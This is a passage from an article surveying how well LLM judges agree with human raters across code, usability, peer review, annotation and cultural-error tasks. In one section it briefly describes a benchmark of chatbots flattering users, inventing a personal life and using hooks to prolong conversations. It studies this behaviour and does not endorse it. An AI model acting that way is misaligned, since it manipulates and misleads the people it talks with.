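| Content adequacy (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness (Java) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness (Python) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
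| Fluency (Java) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency (Python) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| What changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges score below the held-out human baseline on every criterion. On readability, a held-out student scores 0.40 against the median of the other eight, while Mistral Large scores 0.28. With only 124 pieces of code, that difference isn't statistically significant. Mistral Large appears to beat the students when its 0.28 is compared with their 0.23, but most of its apparent skill comes from being scored against a pooled label.

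The baseline works less well for the code summaries. They have three raters, so holding one out leaves two, and the median of two ratings is not much less noisy than a single rating. The baseline is therefore only slightly higher than the agreement between individual raters, which if anything favors the judge.

Most of GPT-4's apparent lead over human raters on contested commit messages comes from comparing it with the raters' pooled scores. On half of the messages, raters' scores for how well the message explained the reason for a change differed by at least two points. On these messages, GPT-4's alpha with the median score was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was only 0.40. Against the held-out human baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

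He and colleagues then removed the effect of selection by splitting the panel. Three of the six raters decided which messages were contested, and the other three supplied both the pooled label and the held-out baseline. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across all 20 possible splits. It kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual raters instead of a pooled label, but the ratings used in that comparison also determined which messages were contested.

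The code summaries had too few raters to split, so a human rating was used in place of the judge's. Each of the three human ratings filled this role in turn, while the other two determined which summaries were contested and supplied the pooled label.

On summaries where all three raters disagreed about content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's lead over people was 0.43 in both languages. The human stand-in's lead was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries and against the same two raters was only 0.26 and 0.30. Each rater took a turn as the stand-in, so the stand-in can't be generally better than the raters. Selecting summaries for disagreement can therefore produce a lead this large without better judgment.

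He and colleagues also examined the opposite distortion, on items where people agree. On commit messages where five raters were unanimous, the sixth rater's alpha with them was 0.93 on what changed and 0.76 on why, instead of 1.00. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the sixth rater. But on readability, a similar correction reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. So some of the reported failures on clear items also come from selection.

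All of these comparisons use the panel's opinion as the target. The original judges usually predicted the rest of the panel less well than a panel member did. That doesn't show who judged the code better, because nobody planted flaws in it or otherwise knew the right scores.

### Newer models and teams of agents

The newer models don't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge on four of the nine criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each did so on two. All three were worse than Mistral Large on readability and worse than GPT-4 on how well a commit message explained the reason for a change.

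This may reflect scoring scales as much as ability, since consistent harshness lowers alpha. The original studies also chose their best model and prompt combinations on these same datasets, whereas He and colleagues reused the prompts without adapting them to the newer models. Even so, a team that switched to a newer model without checking it could get a judge that agrees less with people.

He et al. also tried two methods that combine several judgments. In CodeVisionary, LLM agents score an item separately and then negotiate, while SE-Jury combines the results of different judging strategies. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. On readability, CodeVisionary reached 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out student. CodeVisionary's lead over the student became significant when both were compared with the same eight raters.

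This is the study's strongest evidence that a judge can predict the panel better than one of its members. But SE-Jury's alpha was negative on conciseness in both languages, and neither method was consistently better across the tasks. Combining judgments may also give these methods an advantage over a single student, because it removes some of the methods' own noise.

He and colleagues' proposed summary score, human-ceiling agreement (HCA), shows how a judge can exceed human agreement just by choosing typical scores. For each item, let $C$ be the average distance between two human ratings, $D$ the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ratings, and $R$ the average distance expected from a random score. Then

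$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum w(R-D)}{\sum w(R-C)}, \qquad w = \max(0, R-C).$$

A score of 0 means the judge does only as well as random scoring, and 1 means the judge is as close to the raters as they are to one another. The weight $w$ is largest when the raters agree closely and zero when they agree no better than random scores would.

Suppose three people rate a reply 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings differ from one another by 1.33 points on average. A judge that gives the reply a 4 differs from them by 0.67 points on average, so it is closer to the people than they are to one another. CodeVisionary's HCA on readability was 1.13, but He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 does not necessarily mean more accurate judgment. They also found that human ratings of readability were only slightly closer to one another than random scores would be, so readability is a poor criterion for ranking judges.

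### The alternative annotator test

Someone deciding whether to use a judge may not need it to be better than people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether it can replace a human annotator. Their test works like this:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The researcher leaves one person out and compares, on each item, how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining people.
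3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge, $\rho_{\text{person}}$. Ties count toward both.
4. The judge wins against that person if $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is significantly greater than $\rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
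5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the shop's judge and three experts label 100 replies. When the team leaves out one expert, the judge does better than that expert on 12 replies, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.82 and the expert's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins (p ≈ 0.006). If the same labels had come from crowdworkers, the allowance would be 0.1 and the judge would not win (p ≈ 0.23).

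In this example, the judge wins despite doing slightly worse than the expert. If it does equally well against the other experts, it passes. Passing would justify the shop in using it in place of another expert from the same pool, but not in saying that it is better than the experts.

The allowance made a big difference. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts tried. When they varied the allowance for four of the models, nearly all passed on most datasets with an allowance above 0.3. Below 0.05, they failed on every dataset except one, which contained restaurant ratings. An allowance near zero nearly requires proof that the judge is better than people, so these failures don't mean that the models were worse.

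A judge can also pass by giving the most common answer. The SummEval experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral-7B, passed on this criterion because it gave the top score about as often, while stronger models gave it only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top score would pass, and offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

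Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped two of the stronger models pass on SummEval as a whole. No model had passed without them. Calderon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' scores becoming distributed more like the experts' scores. Scored examples might also reduce some of the shortfalls in He and colleagues' study.

A more basic limit of this test is that its ideal judge reproduces the panel's consensus, including its mistakes. This follows from a theorem by Calderon and colleagues, which shows that the judge that does at least as well as every annotator on every item is the one that predicts the annotators' majority vote when the labels are categories, or their mean score when the labels are numerical.

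Calderon and colleagues test whether a model outperforms people by replacing the remaining annotators with known correct labels and setting the allowance to zero. Planted labels can serve as the correct labels, but only when the criterion is checkable.

Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could get a judge through the test by comparing it with weak annotators, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. Reporting agreement isn't a complete safeguard, because annotators can agree with each other while measuring something other than the intended criterion, as Narayanan found with the SummEval crowdworkers.

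### The human ceiling on subjective criteria

The best evidence that judges can reach human levels of agreement on subjective criteria comes from a successor to this test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and measures how the panel's alpha changes. A judge passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56. The test doesn't pool labels or select contested items, so it avoids both problems that He and colleagues found.

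Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. In 49 of the 71 combinations that passed with the standard prompt, agreement within the panel was higher when it included the judge's label.

Passing the test can also indicate accuracy. One dataset contained pictures of objects whose true categories were known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This supports using the test for tasks with answers that can be checked, but doesn't show whether passing means the same thing when there is no correct answer.

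Results on subjective tasks were mixed. With the standard prompt and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the panel, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.45 on moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, but fell from 0.20 to 0.14 on the safety of conversations and from 0.31 to 0.06 on persuasion. No model passed on persuasion with any prompt, so a judge's success on one subjective criterion is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

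A judge can also reach higher agreement by following the majority. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of annotators usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller group's standard. Similarly, in the conversation safety data, four models passed with their best prompts when the researchers drew panels from all the annotators. When the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx annotators.

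Passing the test means very little when people barely agree with each other. In the simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, make a stronger claim about emotional support. They report that five LLM judges agree with one another at a correlation of about 0.84, which they describe as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling" of about 0.45. But this correlation does not measure how well the judges agree with people.

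The 0.84 is also for five judges combined. Individually, their correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.63. If 0.45 is the correlation between two single raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.80 for the mean of five people. Comparing five judges with five people would then narrow the judges' lead from 0.84 versus 0.45 to 0.84 versus 0.80. Some of the judges' agreement may also be shared error, since Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

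When Huang and colleagues compared the judges' scores directly with human scores, the correlation was only about 0.40, and a measure that handles tied scores better gave 0.15. The human scores were supporters' ratings of themselves, on a different scale from the judges' criteria, so the low correlations don't show that the judges were wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't replace a study in which people score the same conversations on the same criteria.

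## Whether models and experts find the same violations

An LLM judge and a person can object to different remarks in the shop's reply, so the same verdict doesn't mean they found the same violation. Agreement on overall scores or on error counts, which Bologna and colleagues compared in radiology, doesn't show this either. Which remark each objects to matters to whoever has to rewrite the reply, and can help explain why judges and people disagree.

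To learn whether judges and people find the same violations, researchers have to compare their individual findings, because a judge's explanation can be coherent even when its verdict is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used another model to work out which verdict each judge's explanation supported. When a judge's verdict differed from the human label, the explanation still supported the judge's verdict about two thirds of the time. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that the quality of a model's reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases barely predicted whether its verdict matched the court's.

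### How to match findings

Two findings can match in location, type, severity and explanation. Suppose three raters mark the condescending part of this sentence from the shop's reply: "As I explained last time, delivery takes five days, which most customers manage to work out from the confirmation email."

| Rater | Marked passage | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "As I explained last time" | 5 |
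| Ben | From "which most customers" to the end | 11 |
| Judge | The whole sentence | 20 |

One way to compare locations is to divide the number of words both raters marked by the number at least one of them marked. This gives 0.25 for Ana and the judge, 0.55 for Ben and the judge, and 0 for Ana and Ben. No two raters match if only identical passages count, but if any score above 0.2 counts, the judge matches both Ana and Ben, who don't match each other.

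Strict matching understates overlap because people who object to the same remark often mark slightly different words. Loose matching can overstate it by giving credit to a judge that marks too much text. Matching by location alone can also count two people as agreeing when they object for different reasons. One may find "As I explained last time" condescending, while the other marks the same words because there was no earlier message.

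Many findings have no exact location, so people or models have to match them by meaning. This favors vague findings, which can match several specific ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one broad compliment from a Llama model matched six separate strengths that human reviewers had listed. The study therefore compared only weaknesses, where this happened much less.

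Cohen's kappa doesn't suit such lists, because it needs a fixed set of items that both raters label. Researchers mostly use these measures instead:

- Recall is the share of findings on a reference list that the judge also reports.
- Precision is the share of the judge's findings that are on the reference list.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.
- Any-two agreement is the number of findings two raters share, divided by the number they report between them.

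Low overlap doesn't show who is right, as *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) points out.

People also disagree about which findings match. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and then match the problems they had found, alone and in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers gave 52 novices the same problem descriptions and one of four matching techniques. The techniques produced different groupings. An overlap of 20% or 40% therefore depends partly on who did the matching and which technique they used.

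### Usability problems

Usability inspection is well suited to comparing models' findings with experts', because its criteria are ambiguous and it produces a list of violations. In a heuristic evaluation, experts examine an interface and note where it violates any of a set of principles. Most studies use Jakob Nielsen's ten heuristics, which include "user control and freedom" and "aesthetic and minimalist design". Experts usually also rate each problem's severity from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe).

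*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with three experts who had evaluated a public website about Brazilian mining. The experts had worked together and listed 66 issues. GPT-4o inspected 20 screenshots and reported 111 issues. The researchers removed 43 duplicates, rejected 27 issues as false positives and kept 41. Fourteen of the 41 matched an issue on the experts' list, so GPT-4o found 21.2% of the experts' issues. The remaining 27 were valid issues that the experts had not listed.

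Guerino and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 24.3% (27 of 111 issues), but the 111 include duplicates. Of the 68 distinct issues, 40% were false positives.

Some of the false positives were clear mistakes. Nine were guesses about interaction, such as a claim that the site gave no feedback after a click, when the live site did. Three were too general to check. In the remaining 15, the researchers disagreed with the model, for example about whether a graph's legend was too small. A disagreement like that may reflect different standards rather than an error by the model.

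The 21.2% also depends on how strictly one matches. The researchers published the 14 pairs with the heuristics and severity that each side had assigned, so it is possible to apply stricter rules:

| What has to match | Matching pairs | Share of the experts' 66 issues |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, as the researchers judged it | 14 | 21% |
| The problem and its severity | 6 | 9% |
| The problem and at least one heuristic | 2 | 3% |
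| All three | 0 | 0% |

Requiring matched issues to cite the same heuristic is too strict, since one problem can violate several. The experts assigned two or more heuristics to 25 of their issues. But the researchers' own matching was sometimes generous. They paired a problem GPT-4o reported, a dense and disorganized side menu, with the experts' complaint that the filters by region and state made no sense. Stricter matching might have put the overlap below 21%.

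Guerino and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between the model's list of issues and the experts' list. Both lists had a similar mix of minor and major issues, but the model and the experts gave the same severity rating to only 6 of the 14 issues they both found. Chance alone would produce about 5 matches.

### A more favorable result

In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion with GPT-4, an even older model. They tested it on screenshots of two phone apps, one for finding a rental apartment and one for learning a language. Five freelance usability practitioners evaluated each app from the same screenshots.

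| | GPT-4 | Five experts together |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found, rental app | 73% | 57% |
| Problems found, language app | 77% | 63% |
| Reported issues that were real problems, rental app | 69% | 93% |
| Reported issues that were real problems, language app | 63% | 96% |

A single expert found only 17–18% of the problems on average. The percentages in the lower half of the table are calculated from how many issues the researchers rated "not a problem".

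The two studies calculate "problems found" differently. Guerino and colleagues measured the share of the experts' issues that the model also found. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of a master list that combined the findings of GPT-4, the experts and five trained research assistants, so every valid issue that GPT-4 reported raised its score. Combining the experts' and GPT-4o's issues for the mining website would give a list of 93. GPT-4o would have found 44% of that list, compared with 21% of the experts' list, and the experts would have found 71%.

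The master list for the rental app had 133 problems, of which GPT-4 found 97 and the experts 76. Those counts add up to 173, which is 40 more than the list contains, so GPT-4 and the experts must have found at least 40 of the same problems. GPT-4 therefore found at least 53% of the experts' problems in the rental app and, by the same reasoning, at least 63% in the language app. Both figures are still far above 21%, so the different denominators don't explain the whole gap.

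Part of the rest may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4 to identify at least two problems for each heuristic. The resulting lists contain more real problems and more imaginary ones, as the models' long critiques of code do. For example, GPT-4 flagged the Wi-Fi icon in the phone's status bar, which isn't part of the app. The freelancers, who earned $30 each, also found fewer problems in later tasks, while GPT-4's performance stayed steady. Fatigue may explain some of what they missed.

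The input also affects which violations a model finds. Zhong and colleagues gave people and the model the same screenshots, whereas Guerino and colleagues compared a model that saw screenshots with experts who had used the website itself. In the second study, GPT-4o reported 7 issues of aesthetic and minimalist design to the experts' 5, but only 3 issues of user control and freedom to their 13. Whether a user can undo an action is much harder to judge from a screenshot than clutter is.

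Screenshots can't fully explain this pattern, because Zhong and colleagues found a similar one when both GPT-4 and the experts had them. GPT-4 found 86% and 74% of the aesthetic problems in the two apps, about twice as many as the experts. It found 63% and 55% of the user control problems, while the experts found 88% and 73%. It also did slightly worse than the experts on consistency, which often requires comparing several screens.

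Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave a model screen recordings of people completing tasks. Recordings can reveal problems that still images don't show, such as a missing loading indicator. The model considered one heuristic at a time, and the system then merged similar issues. Software engineers who reviewed the highest-ranked suggestions considered them useful. Their opinions indicate whether the suggestions seem sound, but not how many problems the model missed that an expert would have found.

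The same limit applies to *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), in which people reviewed 148 issues that a model had found in 16 product configurators. The figures of 21% and 53–63% therefore come from models that are at least two years old, and newer models may do better, especially with recordings.

### How much experts overlap with one another

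A model that finds a fifth of the experts' issues may not be much worse than a single expert. According to Zhong and colleagues, one of the original studies of heuristic evaluation found that a single evaluator detects 20–50% of the problems in an interface. This is why practitioners recommend three to five evaluators.

Different evaluators also find different usability problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. The effect occurred among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. They partly attribute it to vague criteria, which let evaluators accept almost anything as a usability problem.

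*How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, a later review by Sauro, covers 33 results with a median any-two agreement of 27%. Only one of the studies defined when two descriptions refer to the same problem. Median agreement was higher, at 59%, when evaluators watched the same people use the interface. But agreement can be low even then. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators analyzed the same four videotaped sessions and found 93 problems. All four detected 20% of the problems, while 46% were detected by only one evaluator.

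Low agreement doesn't require different standards. Suppose an interface has 100 problems, and two evaluators who would accept all of them each notice 40 at random. On average they will share 16 and find 64 between them, so their any-two agreement is 25%. More generally, if each notices a proportion $p$ of the problems, the expected agreement is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If evaluators each notice 20–50% of problems, this gives 11–33% agreement, a range that includes Sauro's median. Real evaluators don't notice problems at random, though. They tend to notice the same obvious problems, which raises agreement, and they also report false alarms, which lowers it.

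GPT-4o and the team of experts both found 14 of the 93 issues that either found, an any-two agreement of 15%. That is low, but within the range for two human evaluators. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the experts' 66 issues came from three people working together. A better test would measure how well a model and a second expert each agree with the same individual expert.

### Criticisms of scientific papers

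*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, broken into 2,960 separate criticisms. On average, one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had made, about the same as the 25.8% raised by another human reviewer.

The AI reviewers did this with shorter reviews, averaging 4.2 criticisms compared with 8.8 for people. They may have concentrated on the most important problems, or their criticisms may have been broader and so easier to match.

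About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, but these probably weren't mostly mistakes. Kim and colleagues also asked 45 scientists to rate each criticism, and the scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper.

That difference overstates GPT-5.2's advantage because the prompt limited it to five criticisms and required quotations as evidence, while the human reviewers had written ordinary journal reviews. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top human reviewers, but did better overall because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Their typical mistakes included not knowing a subfield's methods and exaggerating minor issues.

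The models also overlapped with one another more than people did. On a separate measure of overlap, Kim and colleagues found 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found a similar pattern in cancer research. Models named similar limitations to one another, while experts named different but complementary ones, and a model's answer matched the experts' combined list better than any one expert's. Adding another human reviewer is therefore likely to bring in more new points than adding another model. Kohli's nine judges showed similar redundancy, since they amounted to only two effective votes.

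Models and human reviewers may raise the same topics but emphasize different ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), they shared several major themes, but models complained especially often about weak comparisons with existing methods, while people more often criticized missing analysis of computing costs.

### Marked passages in text

Marking exact passages makes it easier to compare where annotators find violations, but people don't agree closely on the locations either. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), models and crowdworkers marked errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. The models also marked translation errors and propaganda techniques. The researchers then checked samples of the marks without knowing which model had made them.

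They judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, and 45.3% of the crowdworkers'. Yet the models' correct marks had only a 24% overlap with human marks when the type of error had to match, and 51% when it didn't. This low overlap isn't strong evidence against the models, because the human marks weren't a reliable record of the errors. More than half of those in the sample weren't fully correct, and crowdworkers could also have missed errors.

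Many disagreements were about the type of problem. Of the 108 human marks the researchers checked, 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category. Models also tended to confuse related categories, such as calling a contradictory statement incoherent. If the shop only needs to know which sentence to rewrite, a mark with the wrong category is nearly as useful as a correct one.

These percentages come from models released by early 2025, and they aren't overall accuracy rates. The researchers sampled equal numbers of marks from each category, so rare types of error count for more than they would in practice. Only the model sample included propaganda, where every model struggled.

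Models also compare least favorably with experts on propaganda. Kasner and colleagues measured agreement with gamma, which compares both the position and the type of marks and equals 1 when they align perfectly. Gamma between expert annotators was 0.31 before they discussed their differences, while the best model reached 0.16 with the experts' final labels. But on the texts generated from data, the strongest models agreed with crowdworkers about as well as people agreed with each other.

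*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) shows how low this human baseline can be. Two groups of crowdworkers marked unsupported claims in short hotel descriptions. The F1 between the groups was 0.28–0.34 when only the location had to match, and 0.11–0.20 when the type also had to match. Experts checked 60 of the marks and found no error in 32.

GPT-4o made far more marks than either group, and another model, o3-mini, made far fewer. On the shorter hotel descriptions, GPT-4o's F1 with the crowdworkers was 0.27–0.29 by location, the same as the crowdworkers' F1 with each other. This is weak evidence in GPT-4o's favor, since many of its explanations were nonsensical.

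### Cultural errors that people and models find

A better way to interpret findings that don't overlap is to have other people check them. *JuICE* (2026) did this for cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked the errors in each text. Native speakers then checked the marks, and an error entered the final set only if everyone who checked it agreed.

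The final set contains 7,470 errors, or about seven per text, while people had identified an average of 2.26 per text. Even if that average is for each native speaker separately, the two together found at most about 4.5 per text, so the models must have supplied over a third of the confirmed errors. Native speakers evidently overlooked many things that they accepted as errors once a model had pointed them out. Some may also have deferred to a persuasive explanation, as a reviewer can when reading a critique from CriticGPT.

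The models also missed many errors. *JuICE* tested newer models on the final set, counting two marks as a match when they shared more than 20% of the words that either covered. It chose this threshold because it gave the results closest to those of a model that compared the explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

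Scoring the models only against those human-found errors would have made them look much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 falls from 0.51 to 0.25. Its recall drops only from 55% to 46%, so precision must fall further, from 46% to about 17%. Many of the errors it marked were ones that native speakers had confirmed but hadn't originally noticed, and these count as false alarms under this scoring.

The models disproportionately missed errors that depend on what something means to local people. *JuICE* calls these "thick" errors, as opposed to "thin" ones, which are on the surface or easy to verify. For example, a story set in Indonesia might describe the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell. This isn't factually wrong, but Indonesians associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0%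 of those GPT found.

The six best judges found 38–69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19–31% of cases where essential cultural context was missing. Omissions were also the harder kind of error for the radiology judges. Missing context has no words to mark, which makes it harder to find and to match by location. But when the judges only had to label whether a sentence contained an error, missing context was still among the errors they found least often, so the difficulty of marking it can't be the whole explanation.

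Adding definitions and examples of each type of error to the instructions raised the recall of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, by 6.8 percentage points on thick errors and 4.5 on thin ones. Its precision fell, however, so its F1 improved by only 0.01. Examples that covered only thin errors reduced recall in four of the five thick categories.

It would help to know what percentage of the errors marked by one native speaker a second would have found without prompting. If it is also around 48%, the models' overall recall is about the same as a native speaker's, and only their weakness on thick errors needs explaining. Most of the native speakers came from university communities, so older or less educated people might have marked different errors.

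### The wording and purpose of a rule

Judges and people may also disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. Suppose the shop bans references to earlier messages because they can sound like put-downs. A judge that applied the rule literally would flag "As promised in my last email, here is your refund," even though it is harmless. It would pass "Try reading more slowly," the kind of insult the rule is meant to prevent, because it doesn't mention an earlier message.

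Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether text and purpose influence models and people in the same way. They used simple rules, each with a stated purpose, and asked whether someone had broken the rule. One rule banned shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean:

| Who enters | Breaks the text? | Violates the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
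| Someone in dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Someone in brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Someone barefoot with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Someone barefoot with clean feet | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models from 2024 rated such cases on a seven-point scale. Both text and purpose affected people's ratings and those of every model. Half the participants saw published stories, which the models could have memorized along with people's answers. The rest saw new stories, written after the models' training data ended. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.1 points in the published stories and 2.8 in the new ones. The researchers hadn't expected this difference, yet all four models also gave less weight to the text in the new stories, which memorized answers can't easily explain.

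A follow-up with four newer, smaller models varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. Correlations between the models' average ratings and people's were at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91. But correlation is a weak test here, because half the cases are clear ones in which text and purpose agree. If text affects people's ratings twice as much as purpose does, a judge that ignored purpose would still correlate with them at about $2/\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 0.89$. The separate effects of text and purpose are better evidence, and both remained under every variation.

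Models can respond to both the text and the purpose of a rule and still disagree about when it is broken. In another experiment, where models were told to reflect before answering, Claude 3 Opus said the rule was broken in 98% of cases that violated only the text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 70%. For cases that violated only the purpose, Claude said so in 24% and Gemini in 49%. The shop could therefore get quite different verdicts on its borderline replies from these two models.

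People rely more on the text when they have to wait before answering, and more on the purpose when they have to hurry. Instructions about time had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, shifted Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash in the same direction as people, and led GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 to give more weight to purpose when told to reflect. Since none of the models had more or less time, Nunes and colleagues argue that not responding to the instruction may show a better grasp of the rule than imitating people does.

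They also tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with different amounts of reasoning. Text and purpose mattered at every level of reasoning. Extra reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, though Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to the text as it reasoned more.

The human participants were members of the public judging everyday rules, so the results don't show that models interpret professional criteria as experts do. The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of ratings for the same case averaged 1.16 among people and 0.57–0.70 among repeated runs of each model, even though the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. If the shop's judge gave nearly the same answer in 100 runs on a contested reply, the shop couldn't conclude that its customers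 would agree.

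## How closely judges follow people on subjective criteria

The shop could try to bring its judge's verdicts closer to its customers' by narrowing the criterion. "The reply must not compare the customer with other customers" leaves less to interpret than "the reply must not be condescending". Researchers have compared judges with people on criteria about as narrow as the first, and on questions as broad as which of two research proposals is better.

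### Narrow criteria

*EUDAIMONIA* breaks an ambiguous quality, harmful social behavior by chatbots, into nine narrower violations, such as inventing a personal life for the chatbot, flattering the user or using a hook to prolong the conversation. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.71 with the people who checked 90 responses, compared with 0.76 between the people themselves. Some violations were rare in that sample, so the researchers ran a second check with 20 responses for each of the nine.

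In the second check, kappa was 0.73 between the two people who labeled each response. Agreement between these people and the LLM judges was 0.65 for Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. All three models had the same instructions, which the researchers had revised until Opus's verdicts matched their own reading of each violation. The annotators all belonged to the researchers' group, so Opus might agree less with outsiders. GPT-5.4 might also do better with instructions revised for it.

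Each of the three judges agreed with the two people about flattery only 65–70% of the time, although the people agreed with each other on 18 of the 20 responses. The judges agreed fairly well with one another about flattery, with kappas of 0.68–0.82 across the whole benchmark. Random mistakes wouldn't produce that much agreement, so the judges probably apply a similar threshold for excessive praise, one that differs from these people's. With only 20 responses, the size of the difference is uncertain.

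Agreement also depends on how finely a criterion divides the cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what chatbots do when a user rejects their answer. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled whether the chatbot kept its claim, softened it, dropped it or replaced it. One expert labeled 320 of the same replies, and a second expert labeled 100 of those. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. When the researchers merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67.

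Alnasser and colleagues infer from the similar kappas that the fine distinctions are hard for everyone, including the judge. But the two experts agreed on 69 of their 100 shared replies, and the judge gave the same label on only 45% of those. A third expert wouldn't have matched all 69 either, but 45% is low for replies on which two people independently agreed. With the merged categories, the judge matched 85% of the labels on which the experts agreed, so it also seems to draw the line between keeping and softening a claim in a different place from both of them.

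This is hard to see from the kappas of 0.52 and 0.54, partly because they come from different sets of replies. The judge can have matched the first expert on at most 62 of the 100 shared replies, even if it agreed with that expert every time the experts disagreed. It matched the first expert on 71% of all 320 replies, so the shared replies must have been harder for it than the rest.

### Strict and lenient judges

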